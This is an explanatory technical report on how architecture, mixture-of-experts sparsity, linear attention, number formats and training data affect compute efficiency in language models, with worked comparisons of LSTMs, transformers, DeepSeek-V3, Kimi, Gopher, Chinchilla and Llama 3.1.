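The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating that far makes the estimated gain very sensitive to small errors in the slopes.

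Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they held the curves in place at 10^16 FLOP, where they had data, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponents, which also shifts the curves inside the measured range, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the total in every case, so that finding is much more secure than the figure of 3,360. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the ICML 2026 conference website still gives an earlier total of 6,930.

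The slope of the LSTM's curve is less well supported than the transformer's. The transformer's exponent agrees with other studies that used similar data, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale. They used a plain, single-layer LSTM. The two-layer version they tested had a higher loss at every size and a lower exponent, so choosing one layer favoured the LSTM. They also dropped a standard setting that had made the LSTM worse, and tuned its learning rate the same way as the transformer's. They accept that a more thorough search for good settings might still find an LSTM that scales better.

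Another problem is that most of the largest LSTM's parameters were in its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. In the published settings, the model was 384 numbers wide and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table held about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters and the recurrent layer held only about 1.2 million. Most of the LSTM's operations went into scoring possible next tokens, and very few into its memory. In the largest transformer, the table held less than half of the parameters. It would hold a small fraction of them in either kind of model at billions of parameters, so the measured slope may be a poor guide to how a large LSTM would behave.

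The length of the text could also affect the gap in either direction. All the models trained on passages of 128 tokens, far too short to test the advantage that transformers have over long distances, so longer passages might show a bigger gap. But training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limited what it could learn even from those short passages.

The study left out newer recurrent designs so that its baseline would reflect good practice before transformers, so its findings don't apply to them. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared one of these designs, a redesigned LSTM, with transformers modelled on Llama 2 and reported that it performed competitively. The low exponent of 0.067 describes the LSTM of the 2010s and may not hold for recurrent networks in general.

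### Whether architecture changes the exponent

Earlier studies had suggested that a better architecture lowers the loss by a constant proportion without changing the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. They compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. As the amount of data grew, the loss of both fell at almost exactly the same rate, with an exponent of 0.0656. But both designs were recurrent, and the study included no transformers.

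In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained three translation models of about 300 million parameters each on up to 512 million sentence pairs. Two were transformers, and the third was a hybrid in which a transformer processed the original sentence and an LSTM produced the translation. The same exponent, 0.285, described how loss fell with more data in all three. The fitted constants imply that the hybrid needed only about 8% more data than the standard transformer to reach the same loss while data was the limiting factor, and this percentage did not change with scale.

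These results conflict with the MIT study less than they appear to. Half of the hybrid was a transformer, and Bansal and colleagues don't expect their finding to hold for every architecture. More importantly, both studies measured exponents for data, while Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent for compute. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β), where α describes the effect of adding parameters and β the effect of adding data. Two architectures could have the same β but different α, and their gap in compute would grow with scale. For example, an LSTM might learn as much as a transformer from each extra sentence but benefit less from each extra parameter.

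In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured the exponent for compute directly. They trained LSTMs and transformers on a 23,000-hour collection of recorded speech to predict the next moments of audio. The exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, with the same irreducible loss for both. Halving the reducible loss took 64 times more compute with an LSTM and 34 times more with a transformer. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but transformers improved faster as the models grew.

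This supports the MIT finding that the gain grows with compute, but the growth is slower. These exponents imply that the gain grows by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.9 in the MIT study. From 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP, it would grow about 8-fold instead of 48-fold. Speech differs from text, so neither figure can be used to correct the other, but the gap shows how little is known about the size of the effect at modern compute budgets.

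*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classifies the transformer as an advance whose benefits depend on compute. It puts the gain at 20 to 50, based on the translation results of Vaswani and colleagues. This estimate is weak support because the rival systems were convolutional networks, which process text through windows of neighbouring tokens, and not LSTMs. They were also ensembles, which combine several separately trained models and so use several times the compute of one.

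Sanderson and colleagues tested transformers of about 50 and 110 million parameters, but no LSTMs. Two forms of attention designed to use fewer resources reduced efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 of the baseline in the smaller model, but nearly matched the baseline in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. This fits the idea of a benefit that appears only at scale, although neither method beat the baseline. Three changes that they classify as independent of compute together multiplied efficiency by 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger. These gains therefore also varied with size, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Unlike the gains in the MIT study, they combined almost exactly by multiplication, since multiplying the separate gains gives 3.7 and 1.9.

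### Architectures that change rank

Most comparisons of architectures use one or two model sizes. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models with ten main architectures, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained every model for the same number of steps on the same web text, then trained each one further on language tasks, including SuperGLUE, a group of reading and reasoning tests.

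The slope in this table shows how quickly a model's predictions of text improved with compute. The slopes can be compared with each other, but not with the exponents above.

| Architecture | Main difference from a standard transformer | Slope | SuperGLUE, tiny model | SuperGLUE, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 0.54 | 56.9 | 78.3 |
| Universal Transformer | uses the same layer repeatedly | 0.50 | 56.1 | 73.4 |
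| Funnel Transformer | shortens the text between layers | 0.47 | 49.4 | 67.1 |
| Evolved Transformer | came from an automated search | 0.44 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Lightweight convolution | replaces attention with convolution | 0.32 | 51.3 | 65.6 |
| Performer | approximates attention at lower cost | 0.25 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

The standard transformer had the steepest slope, although it was not the best model at every size. At the tiny size, the Evolved Transformer scored 0.2 points higher than the standard transformer on SuperGLUE. At the large size, it scored lower, even though it used over 40% more operations per pass through the network. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the early lead was so small and the standard transformer was ahead on another test at the tiny size. The difference is clearer with the Performer, whose score rose by less than 4 points between the tiny and large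 models, while the standard transformer's rose by more than 21.

A developer who relies on small experiments might therefore choose an architecture that performs worse at large scale, or reject one that would have performed better. Tay and colleagues suggest this risk may explain why most leading language models had kept relatively standard architectures.

The experiments also show that architecture affects how loss translates into benchmark scores. The largest Funnel Transformer predicted text exactly as well as the standard transformer one size below it, but scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, compared with 78.3 for the standard model. The MLP-Mixer got steadily better at predicting text as it grew from 67 million to 2.9 billion parameters, but its score on GLUE, an easier group of language tests, fell from 65.4 to 57.3.

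## Sparse models and alternatives to full attention

Doubling the parameters of a dense transformer roughly doubles the compute needed to train it on the same text. A mixture of experts uses only a small part of the network for each token, so developers can add parameters with almost no increase in compute. Most large language models now use this design. Other designs replace some or all of a transformer's attention with a method of storing information from earlier text that takes less compute. Both kinds of change affect how capable a model is for a given amount of compute, and both can produce models with the same loss but different skills.

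### How a mixture of experts works

The small network that follows attention in each layer of a transformer is called the feed-forward network. A mixture of experts keeps the attention and replaces the feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual steps for one token:

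1. A router multiplies the list of numbers x that represents the token by a trained matrix W, which gives one score for each expert.
2. The router keeps the k highest scores and ignores the other experts.
3. Softmax turns those k scores into weights g_i that add up to one.
4. The k chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds their results together: y = Σ g_i × expert_i(x).

Without a correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, which then improve faster and attract even more tokens. During training, developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use of the experts. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

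The total parameters include every expert, while the active parameters are those used to process one token. Experts that the router doesn't choose perform no operations on that token, so N in the 6 × N × D rule counts only active parameters. Capability also depends on the total, because different tokens go to different experts. A model with more experts can store more facts and patterns without using more compute per token.

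DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how far a model's total parameter count can differ from the number it uses per token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the model's parameters layer by layer. The first three layers each have an ordinary feed-forward network of 396 million parameters. Each later layer has 256 experts plus one shared expert, all with 44 million parameters, for a total of 11.3 billion per layer. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts and the shared one, which together also have 396 million parameters. A later layer therefore does about the same amount of feed-forward work per token as one of the first three, but has 29 times as many feed-forward parameters.

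According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the whole model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with the same total parameters and the same training text would have needed

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

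Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Training a dense model with the same 671 billion parameters on the same data would take about six times the threshold. The dense model would probably be better, since it would apply all its parameters to every token. But DeepSeek-V3 should be much better than a dense model with 37 billion parameters, which would take the same compute to train. Researchers use scaling laws for mixtures of experts to estimate where DeepSeek-V3 falls between those two dense models.

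### How much compute the experts save

The first such scaling law suggested that the savings shrink as models grow. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts, using three different kinds of router. They fitted a formula whose main part is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Here N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. The constants a and b are negative because adding active parameters or experts lowers the loss. The constant c is positive, so experts help less in a larger model. They stop helping when b + c log N reaches zero. For the best router, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, which puts the cutoff near 10^12 active parameters (937 billion before rounding). For the other two routers, the cutoff was about 85 billion.

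The same constants show that the benefit shrinks as models grow. With 128 experts, a model with 5 million active parameters performs like a dense model about ten times its size. At 1.3 billion active parameters the factor is between 3 and 4, and at 100 billion it is about 1.5.

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size, and warned that the cutoff would probably rise with more training text. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) argued that this choice had produced the shrinking benefit, because a large model is badly undertrained on a fixed amount of text and extra experts can't make up for that. They increased the training text along with compute. They also split each expert into several smaller ones and had each token use proportionally more of them, which lets the router combine experts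 more precisely for the same amount of work.

With these changes, the savings grew with scale. According to their fitted formula, a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and the factor passes 40 at budgets above 10^25 FLOP. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used models with at most 3.7 billion parameters. The fit also puts the irreducible loss at 0.47, compared with about 1.8 in the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The two studies may have used different text and tokens, but such a low value suggests that the small experiments did not estimate the irreducible loss well. Predictions for large budgets depend on that estimate.

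A later study from Ant Group, *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller savings that also grow with compute. The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, loss fell as the share of active experts fell, down to the lowest share they tried, 0.8%. As the experts were made smaller, loss fell and then rose again, which contradicts Krajewski and colleagues' finding that smaller experts kept lowering the loss. Tian and colleagues found that the best size depends partly on how evenly the router spreads the tokens.

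Their formula for the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model combines the share of active experts, the size of the experts and the training budget. With 3.1% of experts active and experts near the best size, it gives a gain of about 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP and 7 at 10^22. To test it, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks with about a seventh of the compute. The prediction held well above the scale of the experiments behind the formula.

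Sparse models gain partly from a different balance between model size and data. At 10^22 FLOP, the best sparse model uses a little over half as much compute per token as the best dense one and trains on 1.8 times as much text. A developer who kept the dense model's balance would miss some of the benefit.

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives a gain of about 12 over a dense transformer, or an effective compute of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This extrapolates the formula more than two orders of magnitude beyond the test. The gain should not exceed 18, because a dense model with all 671 billion parameters would need 18 times the compute and would presumably be at least as good. The MIT study used a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, which would put DeepSeek-V3 at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates fall on either side of 10^25 FLOP.

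### Where the gain levels off

Adding experts gives diminishing returns. In the formula of Tian and colleagues, reducing the share of active experts from 3.1% to 0.8% takes about four times as many experts and raises the gain at 10^22 FLOP from 7 to 11. Beyond that, the gain levels off at about 14, however many experts the developer adds.

Researchers have repeatedly moved the practical limit. A 2022 study by Zoph and colleagues, which *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) summarises, found that the benefit dropped sharply beyond 256 experts. Later models with better routers have gone well past that number:

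| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 1.8% |

The two Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. jianyuh (2025), in *Read on Kimi-K2*, explains that the company added experts to K2 because its experiments showed that loss fell consistently as the number of experts rose at fixed compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise found that, at each of five compute budgets, as the share of inactive parameters rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss.

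*Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that developers should devote a larger share of compute to attention in very sparse models, where each token uses very few experts, because making those experts larger soon stops helping.

It is less clear whether the gain will keep growing with compute. As with recurrent networks and transformers, it can grow without limit only if the two designs have different scaling exponents. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law, which would leave the gain about the same at every scale. With 3.1% of experts active, Tian and colleagues measured a gain that grows by a factor of about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. The MIT study found that the gain of transformers over LSTMs grows much faster,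 by a factor of 1.9 for the same increase.

Adding experts also increases the memory a model needs, which a count of operations does not measure. A token may go to any expert, so the whole network must be available at all times. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,250 gigabytes, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would take up about 70. A developer with few chips may therefore choose a less sparse model than would be optimal under a scaling law based on operations.

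### What one developer reports from generation to generation

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes publish the efficiency gain over their previous design. *Kimi K3* (2026) reported about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which with 32 billion active parameters comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used, although K2 has over 50% more total parameters.

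The 2.5-fold gain combines changes in architecture with better training methods and data, so it does not show what the extra experts contributed. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes most of the new components as more efficient versions of older ones. The exception is attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers and lowered the loss. Moonshot also measured the gain itself and had a commercial reason to present the new design well. The figure is close to the 2.8-fold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining up to 2023, but a single pair of models cannot establish a trend.

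### Equal loss and unequal reasoning

Most of these estimates compare models at equal loss, which assumes that models with the same loss are equally capable. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by training many models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them used per token, on the same 125 billion tokens. They measured factual recall with TriviaQA, common sense with HellaSwag, and mathematical reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

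Adding experts while keeping everything else the same steadily lowered the loss. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose as the loss fell, but scores on GSM8K rose at first and then fell, so some models with lower loss were worse at mathematics. Among models with equal loss, those that used more experts per token, and therefore more computation per token, solved more problems. Models trained mostly on code showed the same pattern on programming tasks.

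Reinforcement learning on the GSM8K training problems raised scores overall but did not remove the difference. The same was true of another standard way to improve reasoning, having each model answer every question 128 times and taking the most common answer.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes. Reasoning may depend on how much computation the model does per token, which extra experts do not increase. Each expert also trains on less text as the number of experts grows. In DeepSeek-V3, each non-shared expert processes on average 8/256 of the tokens, or about 3%. That may be enough to store facts but too little to learn a general procedure.

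In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. DeepSeek-V3 had 22 and Kimi K2 had 15, both fairly close to that value, but the experiments used much smaller models. They also note that larger datasets might make sparser models the better choice even for reasoning. The efficiency gain of a sparse model may therefore be large for knowledge and smaller for mathematics or programming, even when a single figure describes its loss.

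### Linear attention, state-space models and hybrids

Because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, reading a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention avoids this by dropping the softmax, so that the weight of an earlier token is simply the product of the current query q and that token's key k_i. The sum over earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

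Σ (q · k_i) × v_i = S q, where S = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

S is a matrix that does not depend on the query. The model can therefore discard the separate keys and values, keep only S, and update it with each new token:

S_new = S_old + v kᵀ

A linear attention model does the same amount of work per token however long the text is. Like an LSTM, it carries a memory of fixed size from token to token, in this case a matrix. Unlike an LSTM, it updates this memory with a simple sum, so chips can process long stretches of training text in parallel. Newer versions, such as Gated DeltaNet, also let old information fade and correct what the matrix already holds under a similar key before adding the new value.

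State-space models, such as Mamba, come from equations that engineers use to describe how a system changes over time. These equations lead to a similar calculation, in which the model shrinks its stored state by some factor and adds new input. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) treats both as one family because they compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size.

The compression causes errors when the model looks something up. Suppose the keys all have length one and the model wants the value it stored under key k_j. Multiplying the matrix by that key gives

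S k_j = v_j + Σ (k_i · k_j) × v_i, summed over all other tokens i

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from everything else in memory. The interference disappears if all the keys are at right angles to one another, but at most 128 keys can be if each is a list of 128 numbers. Kimi K3's linear attention uses matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If an ordinary attention head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token, each matrix takes up as much space as 64 tokens, while K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

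Hybrid models combine full attention with linear or recurrent layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes three designs. Jamba alternates between the two types of layer, Qwen3.5 has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for each layer of attention, and Falcon-H1 runs both methods in parallel within each block. Kimi K3 has the same three-to-one ratio as Qwen3.5, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*. *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that the linear layers, besides saving compute, build the queries that the attention layers use to search the text.

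The 6 × N × D rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens, so it gives a hybrid and an ordinary transformer the same operation count if they have the same number of active parameters and training tokens. The error is small on short texts, but on very long ones the ordinary transformer performs many more operations than the formula gives.

### Why loss can hide poor recall

Models with a fixed-size memory can predict ordinary text about as well as transformers trained with similar compute, as *xLSTM Scaling Laws* reported for a redesigned LSTM. But they do worse at copying a passage exactly, finding the value for a given key, and retrieving one sentence from a long document. *Who Asks, Who Answers* cites several studies of this weakness, including a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues.

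Such a difference can disappear in an average. Suppose one token in a thousand is a name or number that a model can predict correctly only by using information from far back in the text. A transformer finds that information and gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. A state-space model has lost the information and gives the token a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. Averaged over all thousand tokens, the difference is 0.0045. For the well-balanced dense model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the earlier example, about 28% more compute would lower the loss by that much. A state-space model could match the transformer's average loss by being very slightly better on the other 999 tokens, and still fail almost every lookup.

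*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) warns that developers of hybrid models often choose the proportion of attention layers to minimize loss, which mainly reflects short texts and can miss poor recall. It also cites evidence that enlarging a linear-attention model's memory brings diminishing returns. Adding a few attention layers works better. In tests by Waleffe and colleagues, cited in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, even a small fraction of attention layers closed much of the gap on tasks that depend on recall.

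The weakness matters most for work that depends on details in long inputs, such as finding a flaw in a large program. A purely recurrent model could match a transformer on compute and loss and still be much worse at such work. A hybrid is less likely to have this problem, but only a recall test can show whether it does.

### Number formats

An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, just like an operation on 16-bit numbers, but it is less precise and requires fewer resources. A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 different values, and an 8-bit format at most 256. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. In a common 8-bit format they are 0.125 apart, so 1.05 is rounded to 1.0. A training run makes an enormous number of these small rounding errors, which can add up or make training unstable.

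DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second compared with bfloat16. The company kept the most sensitive calculations in more precise formats. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the loss in the company's tests stayed within 0.25% of the loss for the same model trained in bfloat16.

At a loss of 1.92, a difference of 0.25% is about 0.005, which the earlier scaling law equates with roughly 30% more compute. Even at that upper limit, a developer who could use 8-bit training to do twice as many operations with the same chips in the same time would come out ahead. If both versions process the same text, their training compute, counted in operations, is the same, although the 8-bit version needs as little as half the chip time and may be slightly worse. If both use the same chips for the same time, the 8-bit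 run may have up to twice the training compute.

Developers can also change number formats partway through training. Kimi's (2026) announcement of K3 says the model trained with 4-bit parameters and 8-bit intermediate values from the first stage after pretraining. This let the network adjust to the rounding before release. At 4 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits. The smaller format reduces the number of chips needed to run the model, but not the number of operations that went into training it.

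## Language models trained with equal compute and unequal results

A company that builds a large model usually changes the architecture, the data and the training recipe together, whereas researchers running an ablation change one at a time. Comparing two finished models therefore shows how much models trained with similar compute can differ, but often doesn't show why.

The table lists five large models, all from before 2025 and since overtaken. Hoffmann and colleagues published the figures for Gopher and Chinchilla. Those for Falcon-180B come from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and the scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta says it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The compute figures are estimates from the 6 × N × D rule, where N is the number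 of active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | MMLU 60.0, BIG-bench 54.4 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | MMLU 67.5, BIG-bench 65.1 |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | close to Google's PaLM 2 Large |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | MMLU 87.1, MATH 61.6 |
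| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | MMLU 84.4, MATH 49.0 |

BIG-bench is a large collection of varied language tasks, and MATH is a set of competition problems. DeepMind tested Gopher and Chinchilla, and DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, so it is safest to compare scores within each pair.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Chinchilla used about 17% more training compute than Gopher if we estimate 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. More complete counts give 5.8 to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher, which makes the two about equal.

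Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for that budget in three ways. They followed the training curves of many models and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine smaller budgets and varied the model size for each. Finally, they fitted the formula for loss described earlier. The estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers built a model at the top of that range.

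Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied on two and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The gain varied a lot between tests. On a hard reading-comprehension exam the score rose from 71.6% to 82.3%, but on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, both models scored 81.8%. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on three of four common-sense tests with about two thirds of the compute.

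The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla used the AdamW optimizer where Gopher used Adam, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. In tests on smaller models, switching to AdamW alone improved results. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, which makes it more likely that some test passages were in its training data, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on text prediction.

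A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. It compared two models trained with 10^21 FLOP each and with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. One had 4.74 billion parameters, the size that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The original constants of the Chinchilla scaling law imply that a run with a good balance of model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated put the figure at about half.

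### Why the earlier advice cost more at larger scale

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of training text as C^0.27, while Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents near 0.5.

Much of the error came from the fixed learning-rate schedule. Developers gradually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the loss. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier study treated losses from partway through its runs as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been in short runs that completed their own schedules.

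At small budgets, where runs are short, this made larger models trained on little text look worse than they were, so small models seemed best. At bigger budgets, runs came closer to the full schedule and the effect shrank. The best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it really does.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites later studies that found further causes. The models were small, and their parameter counts left out the embedding table, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters. The warm-up phase at the start of training was also the same length in every run.

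A model trained according to this advice falls further behind a balanced one as compute increases. In the original scaling law, the loss due to limited data falls as D^−0.28, where D is the amount of training data. If D grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, that loss falls as C^−0.076, while a balanced run reduces its whole reducible loss as C^−0.154.

Gundlach and colleagues turned this into a formula for the compute-equivalent gain from switching to a balanced split. The middle column below shows the gain calculated with their formula, and the last column shows the gain recalculated with the re-estimated constants.

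| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, original constants | Gain, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | 7 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 46 | 17 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two recommendations are nearly the same, so experiments at that scale would not have revealed the mistake. This gain depends on scale even though the architecture stays the same.

In practice, developers lost less than the table suggests. For Gopher's compute budget, the MIT version of Kaplan's advice gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, a far higher ratio of parameters to tokens than Gopher's. Researchers also interpreted the advice differently. At 10^21 FLOP, the MIT formula gives 7.7 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues read the advice as recommending 4.68 billion.

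Many developers now deliberately depart from the balanced split by training a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate this overtraining at up to 100 times the balanced amount for frontier models. An overtrained model is less capable than its training compute would allow.

### Falcon-180B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

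Falcon-180B used slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3, released about a year later. Falcon's developers reported results close to those of PaLM 2 Large and ranked their model among the three best language models of 2023. DeepSeek reported that the chat version of V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. These reports leave little doubt that V3 was the stronger model, but they don't measure the gap because each developer compared its own model with different rivals.

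The balance between size and data can't explain V3's lead. Falcon had about 19 training tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio for a dense transformer, and V3 had 400 per active parameter. With the re-estimated constants, the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.930 for Falcon and a slightly worse 1.951 for a dense model with V3's active parameters and amount of text.

Its mixture of experts probably more than made up for that. Tian and colleagues' formula gives V3 a gain of about 12 over a dense transformer, although that is a long extrapolation.

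DeepSeek also tested some of its other changes separately. In one test, it trained a model with 21 billion active parameters on 540 billion tokens, with and without an extra objective of predicting one more token ahead. The loss hardly changed. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, and the MMLU score fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance may account for part of the gain. A new method of spreading work evenly across the experts had a similar effect, improving programming and mathematics results and slightly lowering the MMLU score.

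The effect of the training text is harder to isolate. Falcon was trained mostly on web pages, while DeepSeek assembled a multilingual collection and credits better data for part of V3's improvement over V2. Separating the effect of the text from that of the architecture would require a model with Falcon's design trained on DeepSeek's text, or the reverse, and the published comparison includes neither.

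Llama 3.1 405B is the opposite case, a model with far more compute and no clear advantage. It used 11 times as many active parameters as V3 and slightly more text, so its training took more than 11 times the compute. DeepSeek tested the pretrained versions of both, along with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, under the same settings:

| Test | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.638 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
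| TriviaQA | 71.9 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.3 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH | 54.4 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.2 |

The Pile is a collection of varied text, and bits per byte is a form of loss that can be compared across models with different tokenizers. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

Llama was slightly better at predicting text, and the two models were about equal at recalling facts. This roughly matches the estimated gain from V3's experts. A 12-fold gain would give V3 an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Llama's actual 3.8 × 10^25. The agreement may be partly luck, because the models were also trained on different text.

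V3's large lead in mathematics and programming needs another explanation, and the results for Qwen suggest that it is the training text. Qwen and Llama are both dense transformers, but Qwen has less than a fifth as many parameters. It was much worse than Llama at predicting the Pile and recalling facts, but better on MMLU-Pro and MATH. A smaller model with a much higher loss could hardly do that unless its training had favoured such problems. The table cannot show whether this training taught general skills or mainly helped with these benchmarks.

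### Experiments that change only the training text

Ablations can also isolate the effect of the training text. Li and colleagues ran large-scale ablations in 2024 in a project called DataComp-LM. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they reported that their best dataset made training 10 times more efficient. Most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another at budgets from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

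Patel and Han varied both the data and the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers used a trained classifier to select useful pages.

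They trained combinations of these with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens in each case. Since loss on one text would favour models trained on similar text, they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain was 12.0 from moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data and 3.7 from moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

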